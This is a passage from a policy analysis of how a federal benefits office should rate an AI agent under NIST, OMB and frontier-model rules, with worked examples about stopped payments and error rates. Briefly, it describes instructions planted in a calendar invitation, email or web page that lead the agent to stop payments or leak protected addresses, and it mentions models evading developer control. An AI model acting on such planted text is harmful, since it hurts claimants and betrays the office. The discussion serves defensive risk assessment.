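The reading matters more for how reviewers imagine the failure. A reviewer who thinks only of attackers may picture a fraudster altering a few records for money, and rate integrity accordingly, while one who also considers mistakes will picture the agent applying one wrong rule to every file it opens. The reading also affects the choice of controls after the rating, because controls that keep intruders out don't prevent errors by an agent that misunderstands a regulation. The office should adopt the broader reading and say so in its written rationale, so that later reviewers know what "moderate integrity" was meant to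 cover.

### A thousand wrong decisions

The high-water mark is a maximum, so ten moderate-impact databases have the same high-water mark as one. Similarly, a system that makes a thousand serious mistakes can have the same rating as a system that makes one.

Suppose the benefits agent reviews the payment status of all 200,000 claimants and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That is 1,000 wrong decisions, though the agent may well be more accurate than the caseworkers. If each wrong decision stops a payment that someone needs for rent, each does significant harm to an individual, which is rated moderate. Taking the highest of these ratings still gives moderate, however many people are harmed.

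The definition of harm to individuals doesn't mention how many people are harmed, but that number affects how severe the worst case is likely to be. Suppose one wrongly stopped payment in 1,000 leads to a life-threatening emergency, perhaps because the claimant goes without medicine. For a single mistake, the chance of such an emergency is 0.1%, and a reviewer might fairly conclude that nobody could expect it. For 1,000 independent mistakes, the chance of at least one emergency is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the office could expect an outcome that fits the definition of high impact.

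These mistakes might also go unnoticed for a long time. A caseworker with 300 claimants would see only one or two of the wrong decisions, which would look like ordinary bad luck. Stine and colleagues warn that an undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many types of information. They say changes to data can range from subtle and hard to detect to massive in scale. An agent with a small, steady error rate can make changes that are both hard to detect and massive in scale.

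Taking the maximum across information types ignores the number of records, but a reviewer can consider that number earlier, when rating each type. For payment status, the reviewer would ask what would happen if someone corrupted the whole file rather than one entry. This is probably the best way to apply the method to an agent, but the wording doesn't require it, and the ratings in the office's table fit a single claimant's record more naturally than 200,000 of them.

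### Raising the category above the ratings of the data

SP 800-60 addresses this problem in section 4.4.2, which explains that a system's category will sometimes be higher than the rating of any information in it and gives reasons for raising the category. Several of those reasons apply to the benefits agent.

The most familiar is aggregation, in which data or actions that are minor individually become serious in combination or in number. Stine and colleagues observe that a large quantity of one type of information can reveal sensitive patterns, and so can several harmless-looking types combined. For example, an account number is more sensitive next to its owner's name. They also noted in 2008 that tools for combining data and drawing inferences from it were improving quickly. The benefits agent is such a tool. It can compare a claimant's address with staff calendars to work out when a caseworker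 will be visiting, which neither source fully shows on its own.

Their examples of aggregation concern what data reveals or gives access to, not how many actions a system takes. Extending the idea to 1,000 wrong decisions fits its purpose, but the office would have to make that argument itself.

Critical system functionality covers connections to other systems. Information that matters little to one system may matter a great deal to another that depends on it, as weather data does when air traffic controllers use it. The fraud unit's agent acts on the benefits agent's case notes, so the integrity of those notes matters as much as the payments the fraud unit's agent can freeze. If password-reset links in staff email would let an intruder into other systems, Stine and colleagues would have the office consider how sensitive those systems are too.

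The owner can also raise a system's level for extenuating circumstances unrelated to its information, such as its role in a critical process or the number of other systems that rely on it. Stine and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistencies with the business impact analysis, in which an organization separately decides how quickly it needs each system back after a failure. If caseworkers can no longer process claims without the agent, the office may want it restored within hours, and a low availability rating for the records would then suggest that something is wrong.

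For the benefits agent, these provisions make a good case for a high rating. The inventory showed that the agent could stop every payment of $5,000 or less without anyone's approval. Paying claimants is the office's primary function, and an office that can't perform a primary function has suffered a high impact by definition. The 0.5% error rate is a closer call, because 99.5% of claimants would still have the right status. (The office may not count its filters or its good record against the worst case here, since Stine and colleagues say that ratings are in general independent of safeguards.)

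The weakness of section 4.4.2 is that it depends entirely on judgment. It has no threshold for the number of people or records at which moderate becomes high, and it mostly says that a level "may need to be" higher, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same agent. The guide does ask agencies to document whether and why they set the system's level above that of its information. The benefits office should therefore record both the calculated level of moderate and the proposed level of high for integrity and availability, which is based on the agent's ability to stop most payments. It can choose between them after applying the other two methods.

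### When one source makes everything high

The same rule can also rate a system too severely. Suppose 40 of the office's claimants are hiding from violent former partners, and the agent can read a file of their current addresses. A leak could get someone killed, so the file's confidentiality impact is high. The agent's category becomes (high, moderate, moderate), which makes its overall level high. The office now starts from 370 controls instead of 287, and these apply to the agent's work on all 200,000 claimants.

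NIST's draft revision of SP 800-60 gives an example of three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The first list has subscribers to a general newsletter, the second has people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third has people who work undercover in law enforcement. The potential harm from a leak is very different for each. An agent with access to a shared drive might reach all three, and a reviewer who looked only at the column headings would see no difference between them.

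Over-rating adds the cost of extra controls and also makes the levels less useful. Once an agency has given its agents access to nearly everything, each agent can reach some highly sensitive source, so each is rated high. The levels then no longer help the agency decide which agent to examine first. A system already rated high also can't be rated any higher when the office adds another permission. Some of the newer methods for scoring agents have the same problem because they also take a maximum.

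Still, a high rating may be right for this agent. The high-water mark makes sense if a compromise of one part of a system is likely to spread to the rest, which is more plausible for an agent than for most software. A conventional system can restrict the file of addresses to a single program. The benefits agent reads the file, the web and its email with the same model, sometimes in the same task, so an instruction planted in any of them could cause it to reveal the addresses. If the office doesn't want to protect the whole agent at the level those 40 people need, the problem is the agent's access to their file.

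The remedy is to separate the data. Stine and colleagues recommend grouping applications with similar impact levels, partly to avoid over-protecting the less sensitive ones, and they suggest separate security zones within an organization. The office could move the 40 files to a system that the agent's account can't open and have a small team of caseworkers handle them by hand. The agent's confidentiality rating would then return to moderate, but only if the agent can't read the same information elsewhere, such as in staff email that contains the same addresses.

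### NIST's planned controls for agents

A system's impact category determines its baseline of security controls, and none of the baselines was written with agents in mind. NIST plans to adapt them with overlays, which are sets of controls that an organization adds or adjusts for a particular technology. MeriTalk, citing the August 2025 concept paper, reports that the overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and that NIST assumes ordinary safeguards such as access control are already in place. The paper describes a modest agent, which according to ExecutiveGov is an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows.

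In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI such as software that screens job applicants. NIST assumes that these systems have a FIPS 199 category of moderate and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. This is a working assumption to help NIST decide which controls the overlays can leave out, not a finding that AI systems, or agents, have a moderate impact. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said in a footnote that it intends to revisit the assumption.

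The assumption suits the benefits agent if the office keeps the calculated level. If the office chooses high instead, it will need to start from the high baseline, which has 83 more controls, and apply the agent overlay to that. For a low-impact agent, the overlay assumes 138 controls that the low baseline doesn't contain.

NIST also plans to publish the agent overlay last of the four. It intended to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October, NIST still listed nothing newer than the January outline.

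On October 20, NIST changed the project's acronym from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the September executive order on what agencies call AI. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the new term keeps the old one's legal definition, and existing rules and contracts are exempt. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress.

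The renaming doesn't affect the benefits agent's rating, because the agent and its data are the same under either name, but it does make the paperwork harder to follow. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* calls this a terminology challenge for governance programs. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so a search for guidance on "SI agents" will miss the January outline, and a search for "AI agents" may miss later publications.

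NIST builds the overlays by matching known attacks on AI systems to the controls that would counter them. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new list for the agent overlay that focuses on attacks on agents, open for comment until December 18. An overlay built from such a list should help the benefits office guard against planted instructions and stolen credentials. It may do less about an agent that stops the wrong 1,000 payments without being attacked, so the office shouldn't wait for the overlay before limiting how many payments the agent can change in a day.

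## Testing each use against OMB's criteria

The calculated NIST category for the benefits office's agent is moderate, and the office has an argument for raising it to high. Both the category and the argument depend mainly on the data the agent holds. OMB's criteria depend instead on what the office uses the agent for, and each use either meets them or doesn't.

### From two categories to one

OMB set out an earlier version of the test in March 2024, in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which officials call M-24-10. It had separate categories for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. On April 3, 2025, the Executive Office of the President replaced it with M-25-21, which has the single category of high-impact AI. The definitions differ in more than their names:

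| | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output | It "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" | It is a principal basis for a decision or action | It is a principal basis for decisions or actions |
| Size of the effect | Potential to significantly affect safety | Legal, material, binding or similarly significant | Legal, material, binding or significant |
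| What the effect is on | Human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, strategic assets | A specific person's or entity's rights, opportunities or access to services | Six interests, which cover most of the two earlier lists but not the environment |

For agents, the most interesting change is that OMB dropped the words "produces an action". Under the 2024 definition, software that closed a valve by itself was safety-impacting if closing the valve could seriously hurt someone. Now a reviewer has to determine that the software's output was a principal basis for closing the valve, and OMB doesn't define "principal basis".

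The office should assume that an agent's output is a principal basis for anything the agent does on its own. If an agent stops a payment and no person is involved, the action has no other basis. An agency could object that the real basis is the eligibility rule, which the agent merely applied, but that argument would exempt almost every automated decision. It also fits badly with the rest of M-25-21. OMB presumes that AI controlling the physical movements of robots is high-impact if those movements could cause significant injury, and its account of AI risk includes actions that AI fully automates.

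Another change makes the test broader. Rights-impacting AI had to affect a specific individual or entity, but the 2025 definition doesn't repeat that condition for decisions and actions. This makes it easier to include an agent that misapplies one rule to everybody.

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21 since. Its list of memoranda up to June 24, 2026, has no title that amends or replaces M-25-21. In late August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), guidance from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), still said that M-25-21 would control if the two conflicted.

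### How an agency reaches an answer

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these interests:

1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
2. their access to jobs, schooling, housing, credit, insurance and other programs
3. their access to essential government services or resources
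4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The Executive Office of the President also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, ranging from medical diagnosis to crime forecasting. The category that matters most to the benefits office includes the "determination of continued eligibility for ongoing benefits", the detection of fraud against government services, and penalties connected with benefits. A use that isn't on the list can still meet the definition.

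The presumption is slightly circular. Read literally, it covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, which is most of what the agency is trying to determine. On that reading, an agency could decide that a benefits tool isn't a principal basis and conclude that the presumption never applied. But OMB also requires written documentation whenever an official determines that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact, and that requirement would have little purpose if agencies could avoid it this way. Kupor takes the stricter view that agencies must treat such a use as high-impact until they determine otherwise.

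After that, the classification depends mostly on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a presumed category without being a principal basis for the final decision. Software that puts a claimant's documents in date order, for example, probably isn't a principal basis for stopping her payments. But the output only has to be *a* principal basis, so a decision can have several.

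The Executive Office of the President specifies that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. A caseworker's signature alone therefore does not take a payment change out of the high-impact category, although what the caseworker did before signing may.

Overcoming a presumption now requires less authority and less paperwork. Under the 2024 rules, only the agency's Chief AI Officer could do it, using a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, who may overrule it at any time. M-25-21 is inconsistent about reporting to OMB. Under its main text, the officer gives OMB determinations on request, but under its closing table of actions, agencies report them directly. Either way, agencies must publish a summary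 of each determination, with its justification.

### What a high-impact finding requires

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt seven minimum practices for their high-impact uses. For the benefits office, they would mean:

- testing the agent before deployment, if necessary by sending cases to the vendor's model and examining the answers
- writing an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the agent must review, and which the person accepting the risk must sign
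- monitoring the agent for harmful effects and for changes in how staff use it
- training caseworkers to interpret what it produces
- providing suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe, such as a daily limit on payment changes
- giving affected claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- letting staff and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

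*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares these practices with the earlier set and finds several missing. For rights-impacting AI, OMB had required agencies to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and to let them choose a human alternative where practicable. The current practices include neither requirement. A claimant can still appeal a stopped payment, and other laws may entitle her to notice of the decision, but she may never learn that an agent made it. That makes a widespread error harder to find. If the agent wrongly stopped 1,000 payments, each claimant might reasonably think that a caseworker had made an isolated mistake.

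A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The office could, for example, let the agent handle 500 volunteers' payments for three months. The office should still record this use as high-impact, because the exemption doesn't make those payments any less important.

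The Chief AI Officer may also waive a practice for a particular application. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. As with a pilot, the use remains high-impact, but the agency's obligations change.

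The AI review doesn't replace a system's security authorization, the official approval that follows its NIST category. The Executive Office of the President describes the two processes as separate and requires agencies to continue with both. Some people asked OMB to merge the processes when it was preparing the 2024 rules. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), it declined because security authorization covers controls that apply broadly, while the AI review covers how an agency uses AI to make or inform decisions. The benefits office could therefore have a fully authorized agent that it isn't allowed to use to change payments.

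### Two answers for one agent

The office can now go through the agent's main jobs:

| Use | Presumed category | Is the output a principal basis? | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a free hour in staff calendars | None | Not for any decision with a significant effect | No |
| Summarize a vendor contract | None | Perhaps for a decision about the vendor | Probably not |
| Change a payment of $5,000 or less | Benefits | Yes, because nobody else decides | Yes |
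| Propose a payment change over $5,000 | Benefits | Depends on what staff check | Yes, unless the office documents otherwise |
| Write a case note that the fraud unit's agent reads | Benefits and fraud detection | Yes, if a payment is frozen because of it | Yes |

Changing payments is high-impact and answering calendar questions is not, even though the same agent does both. OMB designed the test to classify each use separately, so the office doesn't have to write an impact assessment for answering calendar questions. NIST's high-water mark would give the whole agent one level.

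The weakness in treating the two jobs as separate is that they share a model and permissions, and an outsider who sends a meeting invitation can put text in front of both. If a planted sentence in an invitation led the agent to stop a payment, the harm would come through the use that the office had marked "no". The office should therefore include attacks that arrive through the calendar when it tests the payment function.

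The test is also poor at detecting the theft of records. It is designed around the decisions and actions an agency intends to use AI for, and sending claimant files to an outsider would not be one of them. Privacy is one of the six interests, but the Executive Office of the President's account of AI risk leaves out risks to the confidentiality of an AI model's input data. An agent that only answered questions about claimants' addresses might not be high-impact under this test, even if it could leak all 200,000 records.

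### OPM's reading of the test

Payment changes over $5,000 are the hardest use in the table to categorize because a caseworker approves each one. OPM has faced the same problem in hiring, where software may screen applicants but an official chooses whom to hire.

"Pre-employment screening" is on OMB's list of presumed uses, which would seem to settle the matter for software that screens résumés. Kupor agrees that the presumption applies but thinks agencies can often overcome it. In his view, if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, then that review justifies the decision and the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for it. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that a reviewer should find out what actually justified a decision and not just who signed it. His examples show where he would draw the line:

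| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize applications against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and would reach the same result from the original documents | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the record |
| Recommend rejecting an applicant | The official reaches an independent conclusion and cites the application | The official's stated reasons only repeat the AI's |
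| Score or rank applicants | Each score follows from the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's answers, and an official can check it | Nobody can review how the AI arrived at the score |
| Draft the qualification requirements for a job | The agency validates them against the job's actual duties before use | The agency doesn't carry out and document that validation |

This is a sensible account of what "principal basis" means, and it is stricter than the memo's main conclusions suggest. But it is hard to meet its conditions and still save time. OPM wants AI to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. An official who reviews every application in full, and would have reached the same result without the AI, saves little screening time. The more an agency benefits from the tool, the less likely the official's review was independent.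 Kupor relaxes the condition somewhat for scores, which an official may check "in summary form", and that seems to bring back the problem his test was meant to solve.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, makes a related objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). He argues that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without making the decision, and that the agency then applies none of the minimum practices. He considers applicant evaluation the most striking example. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, says by contrast that agencies were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Both could be right, since an agency might be overcautious about drafting job announcements and not cautious enough about ranking applicants.

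Officials may also be unable to do the reviewing. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an Agriculture Department technology official says that staff cuts have made human involvement unsustainable. Review can fail even when there are enough people to do it, as it did in Anthropic's study of paid testers. If an agency overcomes a presumption by promising independent review, and the reviewers then become too busy to provide it, the determination is no longer true. Kupor's model paperwork commits the agency to revisit a determination if audits show that the review isn't working as described.

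The benefits office could check its approvals by giving a second group of caseworkers the original records for 100 proposed changes over $5,000, without the agent's proposals. If the two groups often disagree, the first group is probably relying on the agent. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the first group reviews cases independently, because caseworkers who approve everything will also agree with their colleagues whenever the agent is right. The office would learn more by adding deliberately wrong proposals to a training copy of the payment system and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

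Until it has such evidence, the office should record these changes as high-impact. OPM's interpretation wouldn't help with the smaller changes anyway, because no official reviews them.

### Listing the uses of an open-ended agent

OMB's criteria depend on an agency knowing what its AI is for. Before adding a use to the presumed list in 2024, OMB considered whether it was "sufficiently discrete and concrete" for agencies to reduce its risks. A résumé screener easily meets that description. But the benefits agent takes requests in plain English, and its uses include whatever caseworkers ask for when handling 200,000 claimants' problems.

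Suppose a claimant sends a letter in Spanish, and a caseworker who can't read it asks the agent for a translation. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes translation that directly informs an agency decision, so the office now has a presumed high-impact use that nobody planned, with no determination, testing or impact assessment.

The annual inventories of AI uses don't entirely solve this problem. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the "specific scenario" in which an agency uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. It lists 20 common uses that agencies may report collectively, such as scheduling internal meetings, sorting incoming email, writing first drafts and summarizing long reports, but a high-impact use always needs its own entry. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use should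 include it.

Most of what the benefits agent does could go under the collective headings. Summarizing a long report is on the list, but if the report is a claimant's medical history and the summary determines whether her payments continue, the use is high-impact and needs a separate entry. The office therefore has to consider both the type of task and what happens to the output when it classifies a use.

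One practical approach is to list the decisions that each action in the inventory could make or support. There are far fewer such decisions than possible requests. For example, reading a claimant's record could support decisions about eligibility, overpayments or fraud, however the caseworker words the request. The office would assess each combination of action and decision, and prohibit any it hadn't assessed. The Executive Office of the President encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so the office need not write a separate assessment for every variation.

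A written ban on other uses won't be enough, because caseworkers will find new ones without noticing. The office should also read a sample of the agent's logs each month and look for requests that fit none of its entries. When it finds one, Kupor's treatment of hiring statistics offers a useful precedent. He considers analysis of completed hiring generally not high-impact, but says that using the same results to inform a decision about an identifiable person is a distinct use that needs its own assessment. (A large enough change of purpose can also be what OMB calls a "significant modification", which undermines earlier evaluations.)

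If the office can't keep up with the new uses, it would do better to classify the whole agent as high-impact. It would then apply the minimum practices to some trivial tasks, but it wouldn't have to predict every important one.

### When small outputs add up

Even a complete list can miss a use that the office has split into harmless-looking steps. Suppose the agent sorts a claimant's letter, extracts her income from it, compares the figure with the eligibility rules and writes a summary for her file, which a caseworker reads before stopping her payments. None of the four outputs looks like the basis for that decision, and OMB's advice to evaluate the AI's "specific output" could encourage an agency to assess them one at a time.

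Together, though, the four steps may produce all the evidence the caseworker has. If she never opens the original letter, she is relying on the agent's account of it, and an error at any step will look to her like a fact. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all four will be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), so about one file in 13 will contain at least one error before she begins.

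A chain of small outputs can therefore become a principal basis for a decision, at least under OPM's functional test. Kupor comes close to saying this when he discusses qualification requirements. No applicant is rejected when the requirements are drafted, but they later govern how an agency evaluates applicants. He regards independent validation as the safeguard that keeps the AI's draft from becoming a principal basis for those later decisions.

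A missing output can matter as much as one the caseworker sees. If the agent files an urgent appeal as routine mail, the appeal might never get a decision. The Executive Office of the President's account of risk includes cases where AI "silently declines to take an action." Kupor similarly warns agencies checking job offers that the absence of an AI warning does not replace an official's certification.

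The office should assess each chain as a single use, from the first document to the final decision. OMB doesn't expressly require this, but its definition of a use case as a scenario allows it. The caseworker's review then has to meet the same standard as before, which means opening the letter. If she does, the agent's summary may be only a convenience.

### How agencies have classified their uses

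The latest inventories show rapid growth, although the rate depends on which 2024 count is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at 69%, which is consistent with the 2,133 public uses that FedScoop reports for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that 1,818 of the 2025 uses, about half, were in operation or in pilots.

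Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both new uses and improved reporting, and also from NASA, whose total rose by roughly 2,260% in a year, to 425.

Agencies also differ widely in how many uses they call high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most, 215 of its 367 uses, as expected for a department that provides medical care and benefits. The inventories alone can't show whether an agency with few high-impact uses has safer uses or interprets "principal basis" more narrowly. Brookings notes that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. Anex-Ries says agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact because it doesn't make the decision directly.

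FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a dispute at the Small Business Administration over a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which the agency hadn't listed in its inventory. The inspector general believed the program was high-impact, while managers said it wasn't, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, since detecting fraudulent use of government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers might still have overcome the presumption by showing that investigators examined each loan independently. But the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and it has since agreed to develop one.

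Langevin found that other agencies were at different stages. The Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the Department of Labor had an assessment form that assigns a risk category. The much smaller agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still developing its procedure. She accepts that agencies face different risks but worries that protection will come to depend on how much staff and expertise each agency has. One department could classify a benefits agent as high-impact while another does not, even though the agent affects claimants in the same way.

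The European Union's AI Act leaves less of this to individual agencies, because the law itself lists high-risk purposes. They include evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, granting or revoking those benefits, and filtering job applications. A system with a listed purpose isn't considered high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does narrow preparatory work, unless it profiles people. A résumé screener that OPM would usually exempt might therefore remain high-risk in Europe. OMB rejected both an exhaustive list and EU-style risk tiers in 2024, arguing that risk depends heavily on context and that no list could cover everything the federal government does. The EU's list has taken longer to have any effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the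 high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

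## Checking which frontier-model rules apply to the underlying model

The third established method is to check which frontier-model rules apply to the commercial model that the benefits office's agent runs on. Some laws and company policies create extra duties for developers of frontier models, which they identify by compute thresholds or capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra rules. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer adds safeguards once tests or expert judgment suggest that the model has that ability.

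Nearly all of these duties fall on the developer, so the office has little to comply with. It should still find out which rules apply, because they affect what the vendor has to test and publish. The model's abilities may also affect how far the agent could go beyond the permissions in the inventory.

### Where the laws set their compute thresholds

The laws measure training computation in operations, single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That figure was still in the European Commission's *Article 51* as of July 27, 2026, after the summer's amendments. California's threshold is ten times higher, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted California's figure in the New York State Senate's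 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | Publish a report on each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | The same, and large developers must register |
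| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Separate rules for "serious incidents" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

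Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose the benefits agent's model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold but 36% of the California and New York threshold, so the developer would have extra duties in Europe and none under the two state laws.

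The total can grow after the first training run, because both states count any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the developer spent another 7 × 10²⁵ operations training this model to use software, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶, above the states' threshold. The estimate also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. With 40 billion parameters in use at a time, the first estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below every threshold in the table.

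The office probably can't do this calculation itself because vendors rarely publish the numbers, but it can look for the documents. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model, giving the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The office should read the restrictions first, because a restriction against using the model for unsupervised decisions about public benefits would matter more to it than the number of operations.

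### What the thresholds leave out

The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that training computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. However, developers can estimate it before training starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computation threshold.

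The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. But the developer can't use its safeguards to avoid the classification. In the Commission's view, a model with good mitigations still poses the risk, and the mitigations are part of how the developer manages it. NIST treats safeguards the same way when agencies rate a system, so both methods describe something close to inherent impact.

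In other respects, the EU's classification is very different from an impact level because it compares a model with other models, and the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 might not be if its developer released it today, but an agent built on it could still stop just as many payments.

The state laws target much larger harms than the benefits office is likely to cause. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer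 or user.

Suppose the benefits agent misread a rule and withheld a $5,000 payment from each of the 200,000 claimants. The total would be exactly $1 billion, but the threshold is *more than* $1 billion. Even a larger total wouldn't count, because misreading a rule is none of the three things on the list. Under FIPS 199, by contrast, one expected death is enough for a high rating. So if these laws don't cover a model, the office can't treat that as evidence that an agent using it is low-impact.

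California's legislature expected the thresholds to become outdated. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Enforcement is also getting stricter. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). New York can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November, and large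 developers can already register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposed follow-up law that would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies use.

### Developers' capability thresholds

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because they depend on what a model can do. California and New York require large developers to explain how they define and assess such thresholds but let each company choose its own, so the tiers differ between vendors.

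The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

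Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, among other areas. The company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is getting close to a level. When a model reaches one, the company protects the model's parameters more carefully against theft, and reviews a documented case that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

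Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used numbered AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, Anthropic applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A stricter level therefore sometimes reflects uncertainty about a model's abilities rather than proof of them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on regular published risk reports.

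Companies revise these policies, so the office should record the version and date of the policy it consulted. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release, which gives the government its own evidence about what a model can do. But the testers see the model before the benefits office has connected it to anything, so they can't assess what it might do with 200,000 claimants' records.

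The safeguards triggered by a capability threshold may also have little to do with an office's work. Neither a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents nor better protection against theft of the model's parameters will stop the benefits agent from applying the wrong income limit.

### Two agents on one model

Suppose the benefits office also has a calendar helper, which uses the same model but can only read staff calendars and suggest meeting times. A contractor then offers a third agent, which would have the same payment credentials as the benefits agent but is built on a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training that model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

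| Agent | Training computation | Presumed to have systemic risk in the EU? | Worst effect on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
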